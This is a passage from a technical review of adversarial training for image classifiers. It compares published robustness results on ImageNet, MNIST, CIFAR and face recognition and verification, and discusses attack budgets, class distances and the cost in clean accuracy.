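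Results for Swin-B, a transformer with 88 million weights, vary widely with the training recipe. *When Adversarial Training Meets Vision Transformers* (2022) trained it for 10 epochs and reached 38.6%. Another 2022 version, from the EasyRobust software library, was trained without strong augmentation and reached 47.4%. A 2023 version was trained with strong augmentation for 300 epochs and reached 56.2%. That is 17.6 points higher than the first version, but the training used about 20 times as much computing, counting attack steps. Moving from Swin-B to Swin-L under the 2023 recipe added 3.4 points and slightly more than doubled both the number of weights and the computing.

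Much of the progress between 2019 and 2023 that seemed to come from larger networks therefore came from better training. Pretraining was not essential either. The 2023 Swin-L started from random weights, though its long training schedule presumably provided some of the same benefit.

### The spread among robust classifiers

*Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) reports accuracies for four robust networks on the same 1,000 ImageNet pictures. All four were trained with three PGD steps at ε = 4/255.

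| Network | Weights | Clean accuracy | PGD, 100 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 44.5 million | 71.0% | 46.5% | 42.2% |
| ViT-B/16 | 86.6 million | 74.7% | 52.2% | 49.7% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 197.8 million | 78.8% | 61.7% | 60.1% |
| Swin-L | 196.5 million | 79.7% | 63.9% | 62.3% |

The range is 20 points, large for networks that share a task, a budget and a training attack. Architecture and size can't be credited with all of it, because ResNet-101 also had a shorter training schedule and weaker augmentation than the other three. ConvNeXt-L and Swin-L, almost equal in size, differ by only 2.2 points, less than the uncertainty from testing on 1,000 pictures. That uncertainty probably also explains why this Swin-L scores 62.3% here and 59.6% on the 5,000 pictures that Croce and colleagues use.

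Robust accuracy measures performance only on photographs with small changes. Reznik and colleagues also generated 1,008 new images, each designed to make two of the four networks disagree, and asked 60 people to choose between the two answers. Each network matched people's answers on about half of the images designed to make it disagree with another network, which is no better than guessing. The majority answer among other participants matched a person's answer about 86% of the time.

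### AdvXL

Until 2023, the networks that set robustness records were all trained on ImageNet's 1.28 million training images. For their method, AdvXL, Wang and colleagues added DataComp-1B, a collection about a thousand times larger. Their largest network, the transformer ViT-g/14, has five times as many weights as Swin-L and beat the previous record for accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks by 11.4 percentage points.

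Training on that scale would normally take too much computing, so AdvXL does most of it in a less demanding first stage. In this stage, the network trains on pictures shrunk to 112 by 112 pixels or smaller, and the attack takes only one or two steps. A much shorter second stage uses pictures of 224 by 224 pixels and three attack steps. In a test with the smaller ViT-B/16, shrinking the pictures cut the computing in the first stage by 75% and lowered robust accuracy by 2 points. Without the second stage, accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack was 39.3% instead of 52.5%.

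One-step attacks in both stages still gave 50.6%, far better than Kurakin and colleagues' result. Many things had changed since 2016, but the smaller limit on pixel changes during training may be part of the reason, because a single step approximates the worst change much better within 4 levels than within 16.

Web pictures come with captions instead of class labels, so AdvXL uses a pretrained, frozen text network to turn each caption into an embedding. The image network learns to place each picture's embedding close to that of its own caption and far from those of other captions, while the attack alters the picture to disrupt this match. The same text network can turn the ImageNet class names into embeddings, so that a picture can be assigned to the class whose embedding is closest to its own.

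Wang and colleagues varied the network, the data and the length of training. In the table below, "samples" means the number of images seen in the first stage, counting repeats. Robust accuracy is measured under 20-step PGD, which tends to give slightly higher figures than AutoAttack.

| Network | Data added to ImageNet | Samples | Computing (10¹⁹ operations) | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
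| ViT-B/16 | none | 256 million | 0.5 | 73.0% | 52.5% |
| ViT-L/16 | none | 256 million | 1.7 | 74.8% | 54.7% |
| ViT-H/14 | none | 256 million | 5.7 | 76.5% | 54.9% |
| ViT-L/16 | ImageNet-21K (13 million) | 256 million | 1.7 | 75.8% | 56.1% |
| ViT-L/16 | ImageNet-21K | 789 million | 3.4 | 77.2% | 58.3% |
| ViT-H/14 | ImageNet-21K | 789 million | 8.1 | 79.0% | 60.5% |
| ViT-L/16 | LAION-400M (400 million) | 2.56 billion | 8.8 | 80.5% | 62.2% |
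| ViT-H/14 | DataComp-1B (1.3 billion) | 5.12 billion | 38.6 | 83.3% | 68.2% |

On ImageNet alone, going from ViT-L to ViT-H more than tripled the compute but added only 0.2 points. With ImageNet-21K added, the same change added 2.2 points, so a larger network helps much more when it has more images to learn from. Adding ImageNet-21K also improved ViT-L by 1.4 points without extra compute, because it trained on more distinct images fewer times each. At roughly equal compute, ViT-L with 400 million web images beat the larger ViT-H with 13 million images.

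Training the final ViT-g/14 took 63.4 × 10¹⁹ operations, about 12 times as many as Swin-L. Wang and colleagues estimate that training with full-size pictures and strong attacks throughout would have taken about 250 times as many as Swin-L. Their figures cover only the image network's training, not the text network's earlier training.

Some of the 11.4 points also come from a final round of training on larger pictures, 336 pixels across. It raised ViT-H/14's robust accuracy from 68.2% to 69.8%, even though the second figure is for the stronger AutoAttack. Singh and colleagues had already found that testing a ConvNeXt-L on larger pictures, without retraining it, raised its robust accuracy from 57.7% to 59.4%. A larger picture gives the attacker more pixels to change, but the extra detail apparently helps the network more than it helps the attacker.

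ViT-g/14 was trained only against ℓ∞ attacks, but it also resists other kinds. Its accuracy is 70.4% under an ℓ2 budget of 2 and 46.7% under an ℓ1 budget of 75, which limits the sum of all the changes. Both figures are about 13 points above the previous best for networks trained against ℓ∞ attacks. The MNIST network was much less robust to attacks it wasn't trained against, which suggests that the ImageNet networks have learned something more general than thresholds on single pixels.

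### Synthetic data and the 2025 record

Another way to get more training pictures is to generate them. This had already worked on CIFAR-10, where the usual budget is 8/255. RobustBench lists the CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues published in 2017 at 44.04% robust accuracy. The current leader, from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024), reaches 73.71%, with 93.68% clean accuracy. It was trained on 300 million synthetic pictures, or 6,000 for every real one in the training set. Even with that much data, and only ten classes of tiny photographs to tell apart, it still misclassifies more than a quarter of the test pictures under attack.

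Synthetic pictures had brought only limited improvements on ImageNet until *Scaling and Taming Adversarial Training with Synthetic Data* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) increased both the amount of synthetic data and the size of the network. It reached 71.54% accuracy under AutoAttack, the highest published figure for ImageNet. That is only half a point above AdvXL, and a test on 5,000 pictures has an uncertainty of more than a point either way, so the two results are best treated as a tie. The new finding is that generated pictures can make a network about as robust as a billion photographs from the web made AdvXL.

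Their training also suffered from what they call loss oscillation. The loss on adversarial examples swung up and down, whereas Mądry and colleagues had seen it fall steadily on small pictures. The swings led to adversarial overfitting, in which a network keeps getting better at resisting attacks on its training pictures while its robustness on new pictures stalls or falls.

The loss may oscillate because each weight update removes the weaknesses that the last attack found but can create others, which the next attack exploits. A large network can also fix weaknesses one training picture at a time, without learning anything that protects new pictures. Wu, Huang and colleagues changed the training strategy to reduce the oscillation, and they credit the final result to this change, synthetic data and larger networks.

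High scores from synthetic data call for some caution because they may be inflated. *Rethinking RobustBench*, by Pan, Tang and colleagues, investigates whether very large synthetic collections raise robust accuracy by including images that closely resemble the test images. The same question applies to collections of a billion web photographs.

No 2026 result appears to exceed 71.54%. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) continues the work on synthetic data with 4 million generated ImageNet pictures, and trains the classifier to form internal representations similar to an image generator's. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) still includes two AdvXL networks among the robust image encoders it tests in chatbots that can read pictures.

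## How much does it help on face recognition?

Adversarial training helps a great deal when a network names one of a few people whose photographs it trained on. In an experiment with ten people, it raised accuracy at ε = 8 from zero to about 70% and lowered clean accuracy by less than three points. The results for face verification are more mixed. After adversarial training, an attacker needs changes six or seven times as large to fool the network on half of the photo pairs, but the network also becomes much worse at telling people apart. At the strict thresholds suited to security systems, such networks can reject most genuine users. This section gives pixel budgets in brightness levels, on the scale from 0 to 255.

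### Naming one of ten people

Wu and colleagues trained their ten-person network in stages, a procedure called curriculum adversarial training. They began with a budget of 4 levels, then repeatedly doubled it and trained again, up to 32. Without the earlier stages, networks trained at a budget of 8 had clean accuracy below 70%, and training at 16 made no progress.

| Final training budget | Clean accuracy | ε = 4, 20 steps | ε = 8, 7 steps | ε = 8, 20 steps | ε = 16, 20 steps |
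|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | 98.94% | 1.70% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 4 | 97.45% | 85.74% | 65.11% | 46.60% | 5.11% |
| 8 | 96.17% | 88.94% | 75.53% | 69.36% | 9.57% |
| 16 | 90.64% | 83.83% | 75.96% | 73.62% | 35.96% |
| 32 | 80.85% | 74.04% | 65.10% | 63.82% | 43.62% |

At ε = 8, a seven-step attack reduces the ordinary network's accuracy from 98.94% to zero, while the network adversarially trained with perturbations up to that size still reaches 75.53%. Its accuracy falls to 69.36% under a 20-step attack, which gives a better estimate of the gain. The true figure is probably lower still, because Wu and colleagues tested only with PGD, before the stronger AutoAttack existed.

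Training with perturbations of up to 16 levels raises robust accuracy at ε = 8 by four points and lowers clean accuracy by another 5.5. With 470 test pictures, each robust accuracy has an uncertainty of about four points either way, so the four-point gain could be due to chance. The benefit of the larger budget is clear only against larger attacks.

These figures may also make the method look better than it is. The VGGFace network that Wu and colleagues started from had already learned to recognize these ten people, and it had probably been trained on most of the test photographs. A test with different people and new photographs could give a lower result.

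Robustness also depended on the type of attack. Wu and colleagues simulated glasses whose frames carried an adversarial pattern and covered 6.5% of the picture. The networks trained in stages did badly, even the one that had reached a budget of 32. The network trained at a budget of 8 from the start did best, but strong versions of the attack still pushed its accuracy below 40%. The researchers also trained networks against a different attack, which covered about a tenth of each picture with a rectangle, placed where it raised the loss most and filled with an adversarial pattern. These networks resisted the glasses far better, although their training had included no glasses.

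### From naming to verification

Engineers can turn a network that identifies people into a verification system by removing its last layer and comparing embeddings. In *LOTS about Attacking Deep Features*, Rozsa, Günther and Boult (2016) tested whether this makes a system harder to fool. They used the same VGGFace network, without adversarial training, for both tasks.

The attack averages the embeddings of several photographs of the target, then alters the attacker's own photograph in small gradient steps until its embedding is close to that average. Twelve people each tried to pass as every person in VGGFace. About 98% of attempts succeeded against the network that named people. All attempts succeeded against the systems that compared embeddings, even with thresholds that accepted only 0.1% of different-person pairs as matches, and the changes were slightly less visible.

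The difference in success is weak evidence that embeddings are less secure, because the failures involved roughly the same 41 to 45 targets whoever the attacker was. Rozsa and colleagues suspect that the network recognizes those people poorly. A plausible explanation for the difference in visibility is that a picture is named as the target only if the target's score is higher than that of everyone else on the list, while in verification the picture only has to get within the threshold.

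Six of the twelve attackers were not in VGGFace, and the attack was no harder or easier for them than for the other six. Ordinary networks are therefore also vulnerable to attacks by people they never trained on, and a defence has to work against those people too.

### Adversarial training for embeddings

Yang and colleagues adapted the min-max objective to a network that produces embeddings:

$$\min_{\omega,\,W}\;\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\;\max_{\|\eta_i\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} L\big(f_\omega(x_i+\eta_i),\,y_i,\,W\big)$$

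Here f_ω(x) is the embedding of picture x, ω is the network's weights, y_i is the person in picture i, and η_i is the change to that picture. W contains one vector for each person in the training set. The loss is low when an embedding matches the right person's vector much better than anyone else's.

The outer minimum adjusts both ω and W, but the test uses only the embedding network because the people in it have no vectors in W. The method therefore assumes that if a network's embeddings are hard to push towards the wrong person in the training set, they will also be stable for people outside it.

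Training used nine PGD steps of 1 level each, with a budget of 8 levels. Yang and colleagues also tried TRADES, which computes the usual loss on the clean picture and adds a penalty if an attack changes the network's output. For each pair in LFW, they then searched for the smallest change that reversed the network's decision. The table gives the medians for networks with the same architecture. The ℓ2 figures are root-mean-square changes, so a value of 2 means the change has the same total length as one that moves every pixel value by 2 levels.

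| Training | Clean accuracy | Dodging, ℓ∞ | Impersonation, ℓ∞ | Dodging, ℓ2 | Impersonation, ℓ2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.6% | 1.66 | 1.41 | 0.78 | 0.71 |
| Ordinary, ArcFace loss | 99.7% | 1.72 | 1.25 | 0.81 | 0.62 |
| PGD | 91.3% | 10.34 | 10.23 | 2.06 | 2.14 |
| TRADES | 91.0% | 10.59 | 10.30 | 2.38 | 2.51 |
| PGD, ArcFace loss | 87.7% | 9.89 | 11.42 | 1.86 | 2.35 |

PGD training multiplied the median change needed for dodging by about six and for impersonation by about seven. Architecture and the choice of ordinary loss had far less effect, with the median for dodging ranging from 1.06 to 1.78 levels across 15 ordinary networks. After adversarial training, the medians exceed the training budget, so at ε = 8 the networks still classify more than half the pairs correctly. The change needed in ℓ2 attacks, which were not used in training, roughly tripled.

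The ℓ∞ attack was 20 steps of PGD without a random start. A stronger attack would probably find somewhat smaller changes, but hardly small enough to cancel a sixfold gain.

Accuracy on unaltered pairs fell by more than eight percentage points, so the network made over 20 times as many errors on them. Half of the LFW pairs show the same person, so guessing would score 50%. The network lost about a sixth of its advantage over guessing.

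ArcFace's loss is one of several margin losses, which are standard for face networks. During training, it adds a fixed amount to the angle between each embedding and the right person's vector, so the network has to place photographs of the same person closer together than a correct answer requires. Combining PGD training with each of four such losses lowered clean accuracy further, to between 85.0% and 88.9%. Dodging became slightly easier, and impersonation became harder for three of the four losses. A somewhat stricter threshold would have the same effect, so this may not be a gain in robustness.

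### One-step training on faces

Adversarial training with a single attack step lowers accuracy much less. In *FaceGuard*, Deb, Liu and Jain (2020) trained FaceNet, an older face network, once in the ordinary way and once on FGSM examples with a budget of about 8 levels. Accuracy on unattacked LFW faces fell from 99.13% to 98.27%. The error rate about doubled, but the drop in percentage points was only a tenth of what Yang and colleagues measured with nine steps.

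However, the milder training did not protect the network. In a second experiment, Deb and colleagues tested ArcFace on about 485,000 same-person pairs, with the false accept rate fixed at 0.1%. The ordinary network accepted 99.82% of the unattacked pairs and, averaged over six dodging attacks, 34.27% of the attacked ones. After adversarial training with FGSM, it accepted 96.42% of the unattacked pairs and 11.23% of the attacked ones. Three other, more elaborate methods of robust training also did worse than the ordinary network on both measures.

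The two experiments tested different things, so this result need not contradict the sixfold gain in RobFR. One-step training often leaves a network open to attacks with more steps, as Kurakin and colleagues had found on ImageNet. The six attacks also went well beyond small changes to every pixel. One warps the shape of the face, and another edits its visible attributes.

Those two attacks were the least effective against the ordinary network, which still accepted 68% and 70% of the pairs. The retrained network's average over all six attacks is so low that the network must have lost more than half of its accuracy on these two. Adversarial training therefore seems to have made ArcFace more vulnerable to changes it had not trained on. Deb and colleagues proposed detecting and cleaning altered pictures instead, although a simple detector they trained on FGSM images missed PGD images.

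### Resetting the threshold

An operator who wants to keep impostors out would hold the false-accept rate constant, and adversarial training changes the threshold needed to do that. Yang and colleagues did not hold the rate constant.

Kim, Paik and colleagues (2025) did this in *Non-Adaptive Adversarial Face Generation* for four of the adversarially trained networks from RobFR, at a false accept rate of 0.1% on LFW. They ran two impersonation attacks that use only the similarity scores a system returns. The first estimates gradients from many scores and alters an existing photograph. The second generates an artificial face that looks like a different sort of person but is meant to make the system match it to the target. For comparison, they included a certified network, designed so that a proof limits how far a small change to an image can move its embedding.

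| Network | Genuine pairs accepted | Threshold (cosine) | Altered photographs accepted | Generated faces accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, ArcFace loss | 38.9% | 0.590 | 2.3% | 0% |
| PGD, CosFace loss | 28.5% | 0.484 | 1.6% | 0% |
| TRADES, ArcFace loss | 12.8% | 0.918 | 1.7% | 0% |
| TRADES, CosFace loss | 51.9% | 0.768 | 3.7% | 0% |
| Certified | 84.0% | 0.231 | 25.5% | 76–91% |

Attacks on the adversarially trained networks succeeded less than 4% of the time, but the same networks also rejected between 48% and 87% of genuine pairs. Rejecting most pairs makes impersonation harder, so the low attack success rate is not enough to show that the networks work well. The ordinary ArcFace network that Deb and colleagues tested accepted nearly all genuine pairs at the same false-accept rate.

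Another experiment by Kim and colleagues suggests that a stricter threshold alone can stop most generated faces from matching their targets. They built a network without adversarial training, using a loss designed to work with a threshold somewhat above 0.3 instead of the usual 0.2 or so. Generated faces matched their targets at most 16% of the time on this network, compared with at least 96% on two ordinary networks.

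The zeros in the last column also have a more specific cause. The attack uses the attacker's own network to convert a system's scores into a face, and this works best when the two networks score faces similarly. Adversarial training shifts the scores so much that they seem to mislead the attacker. When Kim and colleagues generated faces with their own network, without using the target system's scores, the faces fooled the adversarially trained networks more often.

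The thresholds show that adversarial training moved different people's embeddings much closer together. An ordinary network's threshold is a cosine of 0.2, or an angle of about 78 degrees between two embeddings. For the TRADES network with ArcFace loss, one in a thousand different-person pairs lies within 23 degrees. If an operator kept the old threshold after adversarial training, the system would probably accept many impostors who had not altered their photographs.

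This crowding is a natural side effect of the training, because a robust network's embedding must move only a little when the picture changes a little. But faces all have a similar layout, and the features that distinguish two people can be subtle. *A comprehensive survey of deep face verification systems adversarial attacks* (Kilany and Mahfouz, 2026) describes the central aim of verification as reducing the differences between photographs of one person while emphasizing the differences between people. If adversarial training makes the network less sensitive to both kinds of difference, it helps match photographs of the same person but makes different people harder to tell apart. A classifier with ten people can tolerate some crowding as long as the right person still scores highest, but verification is less tolerant because it has to separate thousands of strangers with a single threshold.

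The tests do not show how much of the loss comes from testing on people outside the training set, because none of them compared robustness on those people with robustness on the training people. To keep the two groups separate, Deb and colleagues had to remove 84 people from CASIA-WebFace who also appeared in LFW.

### Changes in age, pose and lighting

Adversarial training can also use noticeable edits that leave a face recognizable. *StyleAT* (Shapira, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) made such edits with StyleGAN3, which generates pictures of faces from lists of numbers called latent codes. Its attack, BoundStyle, finds the code that reproduces a photograph, then adjusts it to move the face's embedding away from that of the person's enrolled photograph. The resulting face may differ in age, pose or lighting, for example. The budget β limits the length of the change to the code, so it has no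 direct equivalent in pixel levels.

Training starts from an ordinary face network and combines three losses, which use clean photographs, edited photographs, and edited photographs with added pixel changes of up to 24 levels. Each loss compares a photograph with another of the same person and with the most similar stranger in the batch, and penalizes the network unless the same-person pair is more similar by a fixed margin. These losses are closer to the verification task than the naming loss in RobFR is.

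Shapira and colleagues tested two architectures on same-person pairs, 216 from LFW and 156 from VGGFace, after filtering out people who resembled anyone in the training data. They set the threshold so that 1% of clean different-person pairs in LFW were accepted as the same person.

| Test pairs | Network | Training | Unedited | β = 1 | β = 2 | β = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LFW | ResNet | Ordinary | 99.1% | 93.5% | 70.8% | 39.5% |
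| LFW | ResNet | StyleAT | 99.5% | 97.7% | 84.3% | 50.7% |
| LFW | RepVGG | Ordinary | 99.1% | 92.6% | 69.4% | 40.5% |
| LFW | RepVGG | StyleAT | 99.5% | 97.2% | 84.7% | 54.3% |
| VGGFace | ResNet | Ordinary | 100.0% | 84.0% | 59.6% | 34.6% |
| VGGFace | ResNet | StyleAT | 100.0% | 88.5% | 65.4% | 35.3% |
| VGGFace | RepVGG | Ordinary | 100.0% | 80.8% | 60.3% | 32.0% |
| VGGFace | RepVGG | StyleAT | 99.4% | 89.1% | 69.9% | 35.7% |

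At β = 2, adversarial training added about 14 points on LFW and 6 to 10 on VGGFace. At β = 3, the gain on VGGFace almost disappeared, and for ResNet it was only a single pair. Edits of that size also made the faces much harder for people to recognize, so some of the edited images may not count as adversarial examples.

Clean accuracy hardly changed, in sharp contrast to RobFR. But the test used so few pairs that it could easily miss a loss of about a point, and it measured only dodging. The approach may also lose less clean accuracy because it starts from a network that already works and keeps training it on clean photographs. Face networks already have to handle differences in age, pose and lighting, so training on these edits may conflict less with their ordinary task than training on pixel noise does.

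The defence also helped against DiffPrivate, an attack not used in training that relies on a different kind of image generator. It raised accuracy by up to 20.9 points against attackers who could study the defended network, and by up to 50.9 points against those who knew only the ordinary one. Including pixel changes in the training improved accuracy by up to 9.3 points against DiffPrivate, which adds faint pixel noise to its visible edits, but changed it by about one point against BoundStyle, which makes only visible edits. The rectangle training that Wu and colleagues had used successfully against glasses lowered accuracy against BoundStyle at most budgets, by up to six points.

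## Can the gains in the three domains be compared?

The gains can be compared only roughly. Adversarial training has helped more on digits than on photographs of objects, and that ranking still holds after the corrections below. Faces are harder to rank because their results depend so much on the task and the training recipe. The table gives one result each for digits and objects, and two for faces because naming and verification differ so much. Budgets are in brightness levels out of 255.

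| Result | Budget | Attack | Robust accuracy, before → after | Clean accuracy, before → after | Classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, Mądry and colleagues | 76.5 | AutoAttack | 0% → 88.5% | 99.2% → 98.8% | 10 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 (2019) | 4 | AutoAttack | 0% → 29.2% | 76.5% → 62.6% | 1,000 |
| Naming faces, Wu and colleagues | 8 | PGD, 20 steps | 0% → 69.4% | 98.9% → 96.2% | 10 people |
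| Verifying faces, RobFR (dodging) | 8 | PGD, 20 steps | under 50% → over 50% | 99.6% → 91.3% | same or different |

The first zero comes from the stronger attacks that Schott and colleagues ran on a comparable ordinary network. The last row has no exact robust accuracies because RobFR reports only median perturbations. The ImageNet row uses a ResNet-50 because researchers have trained that architecture both with and without adversarial training. Using the best ImageNet network, at 71.5%, would make the gain 42 points larger under the same attack and budget, so the gain depends heavily on which network is chosen.

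### Budgets and the distance between classes

The MNIST budget is 19 times the ImageNet budget. The ratio can be larger even within a single paper. *Understanding and Diagnosing Vulnerability under Adversarial Attacks* (Zheng, Lee and colleagues, 2020) allowed 76.5 levels on digits and 2 on photographs of faces, a ratio of about 38.

Using the same number of levels in all three domains would not make the gains comparable. At 4 levels, adversarial training could improve results on digits only slightly, since it takes about 20 levels to fool an ordinary network on half of them. At 76.5 levels, a photograph may no longer show the same thing. *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization* (2019) includes an ImageNet photograph of a bobsled in which an attack with only 16 levels erased the curbs and added faint shapes to the white background.

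A better measure is the distance between classes. Suppose the two closest pictures from different classes are a distance d apart. An attacker with a budget of d/2 can turn both into the same picture halfway between them, and no classifier can get both right. With any smaller budget, a perfect classifier exists in principle, because an altered picture is less than d/2 from its original and more than d/2 from every picture of another class, so choosing the nearest class always works. A real network can't do this, because it would need access to every picture that might occur.

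In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) measured d under the ℓ∞ norm, leaving out a few duplicate and very noisy images. Restricted ImageNet uses a subset of the ImageNet classes, and SVHN contains house numbers cropped from colour photographs. The table compares half of each distance with the usual budget, both on the 0–1 scale.

| Dataset | Closest pair, d | d/2 | Usual budget | Budget as a share of d/2 |
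|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.737 | 0.369 | 0.300 | 81% |
| SVHN | 0.094 | 0.047 | 0.031 | 67% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.212 | 0.106 | 0.031 | 30% |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.180 | 0.090 | 0.016 | 17% |

On this scale, the MNIST budget is still more demanding than the ImageNet budget, but by a factor of about 5 instead of 19. The MNIST network nevertheless has higher robust accuracy, so an easier budget does not explain its lead over ImageNet. A budget of 0.3 does not suit digits in general, since on SVHN it would be more than six times d/2.

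These distances are only a rough guide. They shrink as a dataset grows, because more pictures make a close pair more likely. With 10,000 pictures from each dataset, Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020), in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, found larger minimum distances of 0.88 for MNIST and 0.27 for CIFAR-10. The full set of 1,000 ImageNet classes probably contains closer pairs than the restricted set.

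Distances between existing pictures can also make a budget look safer than it is. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) describes a change of 16 levels that makes a picture of a cat look like a shower curtain print, and cats and shower curtains are both ImageNet classes. A random change of the same size has no meaning to a person. Sixteen levels is well below the 23 that d/2 would permit on Restricted ImageNet.

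Neither set of measurements includes faces. Pixel distance would also be a poor measure for face verification, because a change of lighting can alter more pixels than a change of person does.

### Attack strength and the attacker's goal

The two face results come from PGD with 20 steps, a weaker test than the AutoAttack behind the digit and ImageNet results.

The choice of attack can greatly change a network's score. In *Adversarial Learning with Margin-based Triplet Embedding Regularization*, Zhong and Deng (2019) trained an MNIST network on one-step adversarial examples and attacked it in several ways at ε = 0.3. It scored 99.9% under FGSM, 47.2% under a multi-step attack aimed at the least likely class, and 3.1% under a multi-step attack that could cause any error.

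The last two figures differ mainly in the attacker's goal. Forcing one particular wrong answer is harder than forcing any wrong answer, so a network looks more robust against a targeted attack. Some papers use different goals for different datasets. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), which re-tested many published defences, counted any error as a success for the attacker on MNIST and CIFAR-10 but used a randomly chosen target class on ImageNet. Its authors considered the targeted attack more meaningful there, but the ImageNet scores can't be fairly compared with those for MNIST and CIFAR-10 as a result.

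### Chance levels and thresholds

A classifier that always gives the same answer is immune to attack, yet it scores about 10% with ten classes, 0.1% with a thousand, and 50% on the LFW pairs. One way to correct for this is to subtract the chance level from the score and divide by 100% minus the chance level. The digit result then falls from 88.5% to 87.2%, the face-naming result from 69.4% to 66.0%, and the ImageNet result hardly at all. Chance therefore explains almost none of the difference between these three results.

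Face verification scores false acceptances and false rejections separately, so an attack success rate means little without the share of genuine pairs accepted, as the RobFR networks showed at a strict threshold. Digit and ImageNet results don't need this second figure, and no formula converts between their scores and verification scores.

### Gains over a range of budgets

The gain from adversarial training rises and then falls as the attack budget ε grows. At ε = 0 there is no attack, so adversarial training only lowers clean accuracy. At a very large ε, both networks score zero.

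Risse and colleagues give a clear example on CIFAR-10, using small networks.

| Budget | Ordinary | Adversarial training | Certified training | Gain from adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 level | 40% | 62% | 57% | 22 points |
| 4 levels | 1% | 32% | 43% | 31 points |
| 8 levels | 0% | 8% | 27% | 8 points |

Adversarial training performs better than certified training at 1 level and much worse at 8. Risse and colleagues found that, of 22 robustness papers from three major conferences in 2019 and 2020, 12 reported results at a single budget and only 5 examined the full range.

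A curve can also show that a network has learned to resist changes only up to about its training budget. Risse and colleagues found that the curve for one MNIST network bends at about the budget used in training. The network that Mądry and colleagues trained has a similar drop just above 0.3.

*The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* gives points on such curves for both MNIST and CIFAR-10, found with the same search for the smallest ℓ2 change that fools the network. With changes of length 2, adversarial training raised accuracy from 1.8% to 69.0% on MNIST, but only from 0% to 2.7% on CIFAR-10. With changes of length 0.5, it raised CIFAR-10 accuracy from 0% to 65.4%, about the same gain as on MNIST with changes four times as long.

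Class distance doesn't explain this difference, because the classes are slightly farther apart on CIFAR-10. Risse and colleagues measured the smallest ℓ2 distance between classes as 3.03 on MNIST and 3.61 on CIFAR-10. Training may explain part of the difference, because the CIFAR-10 network was trained with a budget of 0.5, and a larger budget would probably have moved its gain towards larger changes. Still, this comparison is the best like-for-like evidence that digits are easier to defend than small photographs.

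### The cost in clean accuracy

Papers on robust networks often omit the accuracy of the same network after ordinary training, so readers can't tell how much accuracy was lost in making it robust. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) calculates this loss for 186 robust networks listed on RobustBench. For 184 of them, Bunzel found published accuracies for an ordinary network with the same or a similar architecture.

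| Dataset and budget | Robust networks | Mean robust accuracy | Mean clean loss, same or similar architecture | Mean clean loss, same architecture only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 8 levels | 98 | 53.4% | 7.59 points | 7.92 points |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2, 0.5 | 20 | 76.4% | 3.50 points | 4.04 points |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞, 8 levels | 38 | 32.1% | 17.47 points | 13.96 points |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞, 4 levels | 30 | 46.7% | 8.52 points | 8.52 points |

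ℓ∞ adversarial training lowers clean accuracy by similar amounts on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, but it protects the ImageNet networks against changes only half as large. Going from the 10 classes of CIFAR-10 to the 100 of CIFAR-100, with the same image size and perturbation budget, roughly doubles the loss of clean accuracy and lowers robust accuracy by 21 points. The number of classes therefore seems to matter far more than the chance correction suggests. However, CIFAR-100 also has fewer training images per class, and different researchers built the networks in each group.

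The true accuracy losses may be somewhat higher. About a quarter of the robust CIFAR-10 networks under the ℓ∞ budget were trained on extra data, which many of the ordinary networks used for comparison did not have. For many ImageNet architectures, Bunzel deliberately used accuracies from an older training recipe instead of an improved one. The differences between robust ImageNet networks and their ordinary counterparts range from a 0.39-point gain, probably due to a weak baseline, to a 20.5-point loss.

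VanillaBench doesn't cover digits or faces. In the first table, adversarial training lowers clean accuracy by 0.4 points on MNIST, 2.8 points for naming ten people and 8.3 points for face verification. These losses should be listed beside the robustness gains rather than combined with them in a ratio, because small changes in a small loss can change the ratio greatly. The digit network gains over 200 points of robustness per point of clean accuracy lost, but this ratio would halve if its clean accuracy fell by another 0.4 points.

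### One method in several domains

A fairer comparison would apply one method to every domain. Zhong and Deng come fairly close, with a method that they tested on MNIST and on networks trained on three face datasets. It works on embeddings, so it doesn't need a fixed list of classes. The attack takes a picture x_s and finds a small change δ that moves its embedding towards that of a picture x_t from another class. Training then adds this penalty to the ordinary loss:

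$$\max\Big(0,\; m + \|E(x_s+\delta)-E(x_s)\|_2^2 - \|E(x_s+\delta)-E(x_t)\|_2^2\Big)$$

E is the embedding and m is the margin. The penalty is zero once the altered picture is closer to its original than to the target by at least m.

On MNIST at ε = 0.3, the method raised accuracy under a multi-step attack from 0% to 98.7%, while clean accuracy fell from 99.6% to 99.5%. The 98.7% is hard to believe because the same network scored only 96.8% under FGSM, a one-step attack, and an attack with about 80 steps should do more damage. The multi-step attack probably missed changes that would have fooled the network. The figure is also well above 93.96%, the accuracy under AutoAttack of the best MNIST network that Croce and Hein tested.

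For faces, Zhong and Deng used each of the 13,233 photographs in LFW to try to impersonate each of five people. The threshold for a match accepted 0.1% of different-person pairs. They also fine-tuned each network with multi-step adversarial examples, as a baseline.

| Training data | Training | Attacks that succeed, ε = 5 | Attacks that succeed, ε = 10 | Clean accuracy, LFW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
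| CASIA-WebFace (10,575 people) | Ordinary | 100% | 100% | 99.5% |
| | Adversarial | 5.7% | 49.5% | 99.4% |
| | Margin method | 3.5% | 27.4% | 99.5% |
| VGGFace2 (9,131 people) | Ordinary | 100% | 100% | 99.7% |
| | Adversarial | 5.5% | 63.8% | 99.5% |
| | Margin method | 6.1% | 35.6% | 99.6% |
| MS1M (85,164 people) | Ordinary | 100% | 100% | 99.7% |
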